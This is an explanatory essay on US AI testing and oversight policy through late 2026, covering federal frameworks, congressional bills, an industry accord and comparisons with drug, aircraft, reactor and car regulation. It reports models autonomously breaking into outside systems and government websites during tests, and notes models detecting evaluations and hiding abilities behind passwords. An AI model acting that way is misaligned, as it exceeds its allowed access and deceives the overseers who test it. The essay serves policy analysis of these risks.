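The administration finished its framework for covered models in early August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the framework asks companies to share previews of powerful models before release. The government did not publish the text. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the framework covered, who had access to the document, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could matter to Britain, whose institute also tests new models before release.

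Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, where he makes the fullest case that the result is de facto licensing, meaning that the government controls release as it would with a licence, although no statute creates one. He concedes that no single step amounts to a licensing regime, but argues that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He argues that companies comply because they saw what happened to Anthropic.

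The White House officially says that it does not approve releases. It calls the framework voluntary, and the June order explicitly creates no licensing or preclearance requirement. On this view, OpenAI agreed to a request it could have refused, and the export controls were a separate measure, taken under powers unrelated to the framework.

The critics have the stronger argument, at least about the summer of 2026. OpenAI clearly did not want a limited launch, yet it waited 12 days for the government's agreement. It had just watched a competitor lose two products, so it is unlikely to have treated the request as optional. But the evidence comes from only two companies and doesn't show how the system worked once the framework was complete. Because the framework's text is secret, outsiders can't easily find out whether the government has ever rejected a model, or on what grounds.

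That secrecy is the biggest difference from drug approval. The FDA works from a published statute, and a company can get a hearing and appeal to a court. Conner does not object to government power over releases in itself, and he accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Otherwise, he warns, a president could hold up one company's model while letting through one from a competitor he had invested in.

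This worry has some basis in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In August a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. That ruling stood as of mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

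The government's own testers may also have lost some independence. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story that PBS News carried in November, reported that officials at CAISI's successor had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The successor, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is meant to be an independent division of the Commerce Department.

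### The Hugging Face breach and the summer's bills

In July OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a startup that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes the attack as inadvertent and autonomous.

Two bills followed on 23 July, but only one clearly responded to the breach. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, cited the breach when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). It would also allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a shutdown. California's legislature had included a shutdown requirement in SB 1047 two years earlier.

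The other bill was the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced with Trahan among its sponsors. The two had been negotiating over AI legislation since well before the breach. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's main parts as risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers. The bill would also have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. In *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, Restrepo (2026) thought it could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI.

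More incidents came to light over the next few weeks. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted signs that the systems were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered other companies' systems during tests.

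The June framework was poorly suited to these failures because it lets the government examine a model shortly before public release, and these models did their damage earlier, while their developers were still testing them. The state laws would not have helped much either. California's definition of a critical safety incident depends mostly on death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a company might not have to report a break-in that hurt nobody. The classified tests measured roughly the right ability, hacking, but even a good test is little use if the model can reach the internet during it.

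### September in the Senate

By mid-September, several groups of senators were pushing for legislation. Public alarm had risen after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could cause human extinction, an episode described in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month. In the essay *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, California Senator Schiff (2026) called for a law that would put independent monitors inside every frontier company. Some companies had already suggested such monitors.

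Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were meanwhile pressing for a vote on their own legislation. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, written before any of the 2026 incidents, would have created a federal testing programme to supply Congress with evidence for later regulation, and would have required anyone deploying an advanced system to take part.

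On 16 September a coalition of campaign groups wrote to the Senate's leaders, citing the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts" (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026). The groups asked for safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. One signatory, Public Citizen, had sued the NRC decades earlier for accepting the nuclear industry's promises in place of binding training rules.

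On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that negotiations had stalled and that senators might not even manage to introduce a bipartisan bill before the November elections.

### The September accord and the task force

On the same day, President Trump and the heads of six companies reached an agreement called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which appears in later accounts as SpaceX, its owner. Microsoft and Amazon were not among them. The agreement's four points centred on independent audits and internal controls. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

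Trump then assigned the follow-up to a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. In *Trump unveils AI task force*, Ruberry (2026) reported on 4 October that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead it. Choosing an intelligence chief fits the June order, under which the NSA decides which models the framework covers.

On 9 October, Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal use. A State Department spokesman said that a model under test had submitted visa applications. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) links this to the task force's first formal "action". By 16 October, the task force had begun work with a 120-day deadline and told AI companies to report incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with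 a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

The accord itself had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. The White House then published what each company had agreed to do, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

- By 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models.
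- By the same date, hire an external auditor.
- Also by 31 December, announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place.
- By the same January date, aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The commitments remain voluntary. Semafor called the accord "nonbinding", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026) reports that it carries no penalties for missing a date. No deadline applies to the auditors' work, so a company can meet the December target by signing a contract. The companies also write the standards they have promised to adopt by the end of January.

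The accord improves on the 2023 pledges. It names steps that outsiders can check, such as whether a company has hired an auditor, and the government requesting these steps has already shown what it can do to a company's products. Voluntary cooperation was also giving officials important information. In early December Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and said in a joint statement that they had told the US government first. But voluntary cooperation is harder to rely on when a company's tests have gone badly just before a launch than when the company has good news to share or wants help with a problem.

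### Three bills in December

Anthropic had been circulating its own bill in Congress, and Politico published a copy on 16 October. Under the bill, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that this was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. The comparison with the existing situation partly reflects how much control the administration had taken without a statute. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, although Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording.

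By early December Congress had three stronger proposals. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, had outlined their SAFE AI Act on 19 November. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies were writing their own rules while their models broke out of test environments. Maloy wanted companies to "show they've done their homework" before wide release. The sponsors published a full draft on 2 December, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Senator Schiff announced his MONITOR Act the next day. Trahan had also revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte's formal backing.

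Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the June draft and the Senate negotiators' September text both would have.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
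|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Jacobs, Beyer (Democrats) and Maloy (Republican) | Schiff (Democrat) | Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who tests | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Release | A model must meet government safety standards | A model needs approval first | No binding federal safety standards |
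| Who may block | The Commerce Secretary | The government, by withholding approval | The government, if a model is dangerous |

Hashim and colleagues call MONITOR a licensing regime and say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration is already doing. In drug regulation terms, it is closer to premarket approval, because each model would need its own permission. MONITOR would give the government's power a basis in statute. Its procedure for refusals would determine whether it also met Conner's demand for disclosure and review by the courts.

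SAFE departs further from the older American mandates, which leave the main testing to companies. Under SAFE, government staff would work inside the company and test models before the company used them internally, as well as before release. This would fit the summer's incidents much better than a review just before launch, although it might still miss a break-in during the first round of tests. The bill would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, which fits what happened to Hugging Face fairly well.

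It would also let CAISI go beyond testing and require a company to limit how fast its models' abilities grow, or the resources used to develop them, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their own successors without people.

Government testing on this scale would need many more expert evaluators than an agency can hire quickly, which may be one reason for the bill's slow timetable. The Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would take effect almost at once, but most of the other duties would start only after 18 months, which means mid-2028 even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027. Hashim and colleagues call this delay SAFE's biggest problem. They give no start dates for MONITOR or FRONTIER, so their comparison doesn't show whether either would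 take effect sooner.

MONITOR and FRONTIER would avoid some of the hiring problem by relying on outside organisations. That raises the question of who pays the testers and who can dismiss them. The same question applies to the auditors that companies are hiring under the September accord.

None of the three was close to passing in early December. SAFE, the only one with a Republican sponsor, was still a discussion draft. Unpassed bills lapse when the sitting Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to start again in a new Congress where Democrats have more power. That week's hearings with the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, were mainly about whether its chips had reached China.

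California again acted before Congress. On 7 December, state senators introduced a package of bills that would temporarily ban self-improving AI, strengthen human oversight, create safety standards and require emergency plans for shutting down unsafe systems, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 also included a shutdown requirement.

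## Does AI testing need a disaster first?

By early December 2026, no AI accident had killed nearly as many people as the elixir did, and Congress had not passed a testing mandate for AI. Many people who work on AI policy think the two facts are connected. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for government approval of AI models, opens with the elixir story and suggests that the United States may be in a similar quiet period before an AI disaster. People who expect a disaster disagree about whether it would produce good law and whether waiting for it is too dangerous.

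### Waiting, preparing and acting early

*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, an essay on a forum for people concerned with AI risk and other causes, argues that "without a warning shot, humans tend not to act." Its writer changed diet almost immediately after a bad blood test, having not done so from general knowledge of the risk. Some people apply this reasoning to governments and think compulsory oversight, or a pause in development, may become politically possible only after a concrete incident. They want drafts and public commitments ready beforehand so that panic and commercial interests have less influence on the response. History partly supports them. Congress acted within a year in 1938, 1962 and 1966, when it already had a bill, but it also introduced reactor licensing and food additive regulation without a disaster.

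Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for a halt to frontier AI development, think it would be reckless to rely on such an incident. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the book's online supplement, argues that an AI far more capable than people would not make a clumsy mistake that left people time to respond. Any disaster that people could learn from would therefore come from a weaker system, and companies could explain it away. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies might say the world now needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

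Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that governments learn much from shocks. COVID-19 drew the world's attention to laboratory safety, yet governments did not ban the riskiest research on making viruses more dangerous. Officials who already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq used the attacks of 11 September 2001 to justify doing so, although Iraq had little to do with the attacks. Society survived every accident that preceded the older testing laws, so those laws can't show whether anyone would be able to respond after an AI disaster. They do support the worry that responses will be misdirected, most clearly in the mismatch between thalidomide and the 1962 law.

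Other campaigners are more hopeful. A congressman in 1937 had little personal reason to act before a disaster, because the next bad medicine was unlikely to kill him. A sufficiently dangerous AI would threaten politicians along with everyone else, so these campaigners expect leaders who understand the risk to treat it like a possible war. They think demonstrations, expert statements and less harmful incidents such as the Hugging Face breach could be enough to make governments act. They point to nuclear weapons, whose power governments recognised before anyone had set one off. After the Second World War, though, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament but could not agree on the details.

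Near misses only sometimes change policy. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 changed almost nothing, while the United States' narrow escape from thalidomide helped to pass a law. In AI, the announcement of Mythos's hacking ability was enough to change federal policy. Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, expects most near misses to have little political effect. A test that catches a dangerous model before release rarely makes national news, and neither does a supplier who becomes suspicious of an AI agent's order for pathogens. The writer Gwern, quoted in a comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, points out that near misses can also reassure people. Some conclude from the Cold War's near misses that nuclear war was never likely, because no city was destroyed.

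Some people who take AI risk seriously still want more evidence before strict laws are passed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said before the summer's incidents that much stronger action should depend on better evidence of imminent, concrete danger, and on knowing enough about the danger to write rules that would address it. Governor Newsom objected to SB 1047 partly because it might give the public a false sense of security. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) quotes an international panel of scientists that called the problem an "evidence dilemma". The panel wrote that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", but that waiting could leave society unprepared.

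Early rules can also delay useful products and protect large companies, which can spread the cost of compliance over more sales. Peltzman's argument about the drugs that never reached patients after 1962 would apply to AI too, although his estimate of the loss was weak. The best historical support for caution about early rules is reactor licensing, where reviewers working before any major accident concentrated on the wrong kind of accident.

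But waiting is also risky, because early technical choices are hard to reverse. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of the internet, whose designers wrote its basic rules for a small, trusted community. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the machines online, and within a day it had compromised 5 to 10 per cent of them. A court convicted him, but the weaknesses his program had exposed remained.

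### What would make a warning shot effective

Some researchers who favour a halt to frontier development have drawn up a list of conditions for an effective warning shot:

- It is likely to happen.
- It is timely, meaning that a response can still prevent something worse.
- It is visceral, so that people feel its effects or can easily picture them.
- It is sudden, so that society does not gradually get used to the problem.
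- It is unexpected enough to make people reconsider what they believe.
- People attribute it to AI.
- It turns people against further AI development instead of making them want more.
- Somebody has a suitable policy ready, and people in a position to argue for it.

The last condition is close to Kingdon's idea of a ready proposal. The researchers leave it out of their scoring because it depends more on advocates' preparation than on the event.

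An AI-assisted pandemic would be visceral, sudden and unexpected, but it would be hard to attribute to AI. Scientists still disagree about where the 1918 influenza began, and a virus might carry no sign that AI had helped design it. An AI company might not have kept the relevant conversations, or might prefer to hide them. AI would probably also help develop the vaccines, which would strengthen the case for building more AI.

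Cyberattacks on essential services have happened many times, so the researchers can compare real cases. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, and the operator shut down the pipeline. Drivers in the south-eastern United States queued for petrol, and the White House got involved. In 2015 hackers had used more sophisticated methods to cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians, but power returned within hours and the attack made little lasting impression outside the security field. The researchers conclude that disruption to daily life matters more than technical skill. They still worry that people will get used to such attacks, or will respond mainly by buying AI for defence. Military uses of AI are unlikely to turn people against it, because armies usually want more of a weapon they have seen work.

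Leicht also expects it to be hard to establish whether AI contributed to a disaster. After a large cyberattack, investigators might not establish AI's role until public attention had moved on and legislators had settled for new security rules for power companies. He therefore wants policy organisations to get much better at quickly identifying AI's role in a harm. He also thinks the first major shock will matter most, because politicians will respond by taking positions that later events may not change. If that shock is a faked video that causes a market panic, the resulting law may do little about more dangerous systems. He compares such a law to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that German forces went around in 1940.

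The older cases suggest that an event need not meet every condition on the list. The elixir deaths met nearly all of them. Thalidomide met fewer because its harm came to light slowly, but Kefauver had a bill ready and his staff publicised the case.

### Borrowing from drugs, aircraft, reactors and cars

Governments that want compulsory testing must also choose a regime. *Certified Safe* takes its main ideas from the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. A model would enter the process if its developer planned to use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it. That was the threshold for reporting under President Biden's 2023 order. The process would then work like this:

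1. Before training, the developer describes the model, its security arrangements and what it should be able to do at set points during training. Training can start only after the regulator authorises it.
2. During training, the developer tests intermediate versions against those predictions. It also agrees with the regulator on a "certification basis", a list of requirements for release, and on experiments to test each one.
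3. After training, the developer runs the experiments. Officials get full access to the model and repeat a sample of the tests, preferably without saying in advance which ones.
4. If the model passes, the regulator certifies it for particular uses. The developer must then report incidents and accept inspections, and the regulator can withdraw the certificate.

The two permissions resemble a reactor's construction permit and operating licence, so Justice Douglas's worry about momentum also applies once a developer has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training. But a review that begins before training can also address the theft of a model or its use inside the company, which a review just before release would come too late to prevent.

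Others start from drugs and medical devices. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, saying that "we cannot rely on the goodwill of AI companies". The institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) examines what regulators of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which developers build other products, can learn from the FDA. According to Digital Watch's *Ada Lovelace institute publishes new report on applying FDA oversight Lessons*, the paper proposes applying the FDA's principles for high-risk medical devices. *Certified Safe* cites the paper for several points about checks after approval, including the FDA's review of new safety data on approved drugs every six to twelve months.

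Daniel Carpenter, whose history of the FDA covers the 1962 amendments, and Carson Ezell examined the drug model in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). In a passage that *Certified Safe* quotes, they argue that approval works with "large samples and well-defined risks", which is a poor match for AI. They also credit approval with giving drug companies a strong incentive to behave well in front of the regulator, because their profits depend on future approvals. *Certified Safe* extends the point to AI developers, whose models go out of date quickly.

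Car safety offers a less demanding precedent. Bommasani and colleagues, whose report Newsom requested around the time he vetoed SB 1047, point out that the federal government required seat belts in new cars in 1968 without making cars less useful. Their "trust but verify" approach is closer to self-certification than to approval. Developers would publish information about their tests and safety practices, outside evaluators would check it, and the law would protect whistleblowers. Companies or users would also report harm after release. The report does not endorse a particular bill, but SB 53, which Newsom signed three months later, follows much of this approach. Self-certification of cars depends on exact tests, which neither the report nor SB 53 provides.

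### Problems with testing a general-purpose model

A drug trial has an endpoint, the measurement that decides whether the treatment worked. The FDA can choose one because the drug's label specifies its use, whereas people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything. Aircraft regulators have thousands of detailed requirements, many of which address a foreseen failure. For example, a flight attendant must be able to enter the cockpit if the pilots become incapacitated. *Certified Safe* rates the lack of an equivalent list for AI as a "deep" challenge, meaning it needs much more work before approval can succeed.

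The AI Now Institute (2024), another research group, thinks FDA-style review works best for particular applications. A regulator can test whether a program that reads X-rays finds tumours, but it may be impossible to list in advance every harm that the underlying model could cause. The institute suggests drawing on financial regulation to handle risks that spread through a whole system. ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* describes a study, based on published research and interviews with experts, which found that evaluations are useful but not enough on their own to establish that a product is safe.

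A model may also behave differently when someone tests it. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road. An employee told regulators in 2015. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that models can often detect an evaluation, so an AI test could mislead officials even when nobody at the company intends to cheat. A company could also cheat deliberately, since researchers have trained models to hide abilities unless the user enters a password.

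Frequent updates cause a different problem. A 180-day review like the FDA's would be slow for AI, since Anthropic was selling a newer version of Fable less than five months after the June export controls. *Certified Safe* would require a developer to repeat a large sample of tests if it changed a model during the review. After release, the developer would report planned safety changes and repeat some tests while people kept using the model. This is a sensible compromise, but officials would still have to decide which changes were small.

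A company can also use a model internally before offering it to anyone else, so approval at the point of sale would come too late to prevent harm like the summer's break-ins. Bommasani and colleagues compare AI with biological research, where safety rules cover work inside the laboratory whether or not anyone plans to sell the results. *Certified Safe* describes secret internal use as another deep challenge and relies partly on whistleblowers to expose it.

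Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, makes later enforcement much harder because anyone can then run, copy and alter the model. Officials could recover most of the elixir in 1937, but nobody could recover a file that thousands of people had copied. Testing before publication would matter more for an open-weight model, and it should include attempts to remove the safeguards, because users can do the same.

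The expected fall in training costs complicates all of these schemes. *Certified Safe* estimated in 2024 that a model with the abilities expected at its threshold cost more than $150 million to train, and it expected the cost to fall to $1 million by 2028. If the regulator left the threshold unchanged, cheaper methods could produce dangerous models below it, while cheaper chips would bring many more small developers above it. This weakens the paper's claim that having many developers is only a "shallow" challenge, which assumes frontier training will remain expensive.

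### One release under three regimes

Suppose a company called Alder finishes training a model on 1 March and wants to offer it online on 1 April. The government is most worried that people will use the model to break into computer networks. Officials have designed a test that gives the model, with its safeguards on, 100 requests to break into simulated networks. Alder runs the test, and the model breaks in once. The table applies simplified versions of the drug, car and reactor rules to the release.

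| | Approval | Self-certification | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Alder, and officials review the results | Alder, and officials may test the model after release | Alder, with inspectors on site |
| What counts as passing | Officials accept the evidence on hacking and any other serious hazard | No more than 2 break-ins in 100 attempts | The model and the company's safeguards meet the licence conditions |
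| If the regulator stays silent | Alder cannot release the model | Alder releases it on 1 April | Alder cannot train or run the model |
| Use inside the company before release | Allowed, unless the law covers it separately | Allowed | Allowed only within the licence |
| What an update triggers | A new review if the change is significant | A new certificate from Alder, with no wait | Permission if the change goes beyond the licence limits |

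Under approval, officials might ask what the model can do when a user connects it to other hacking software, even if no published standard mentions this. Alder could face a 180-day review ending on 28 August. Under default clearance like that of 1938, Alder could launch after 60 days, on 30 April, if nobody objected. If Alder retrained the model in June to follow longer instructions, officials would have to decide whether the March results still applied.

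With self-certification, Alder launches on time. In May a government contractor repeats the test and counts three break-ins, one over the limit. Alder may have done nothing wrong, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. A model that breaks in 1 per cent of the time would fail this test about once in 13 tries. One that breaks in 4 per cent of the time, twice the limit, would pass almost one time in four. The crash dummy had much the same problem in 1972, but this one is easier to fix. With 2,000 attempts and a limit of 40 break-ins, both errors would almost disappear, and repeating a software test is much cheaper than crashing more cars.

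More attempts would not help if the simulated networks were unrealistic or the model recognised the test. If the model also turned out to be good at helping people make a poison, and no standard covered this, the government would have to act after release. Alder could switch off its online service within hours, far faster than a carmaker can repair a million cars. But if it had published the model's weights, people could keep using their copies.

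Under licensing, Alder would have needed permission before it started training. Inspectors could have checked whether the test computers were connected to the internet, since such a connection let Anthropic's models reach real companies. The licence could also have limited the model's abilities, much as a reactor licence limits power, so that Alder could make small updates without asking permission. If the June retraining had pushed the model past a limit, Alder would have had to stop and apply to change the licence.

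Licensing therefore fits the incidents of 2026 best, because it covers a company's conduct during development as well as the finished product. Approval seems better suited to specific uses such as medical diagnosis, where officials can choose which outcome to measure, and self-certification seems better suited to hazards that a repeatable test can measure. But licensing still depends on good tests, and the examinations that reactor operators took before the Three Mile Island accident were inadequate.
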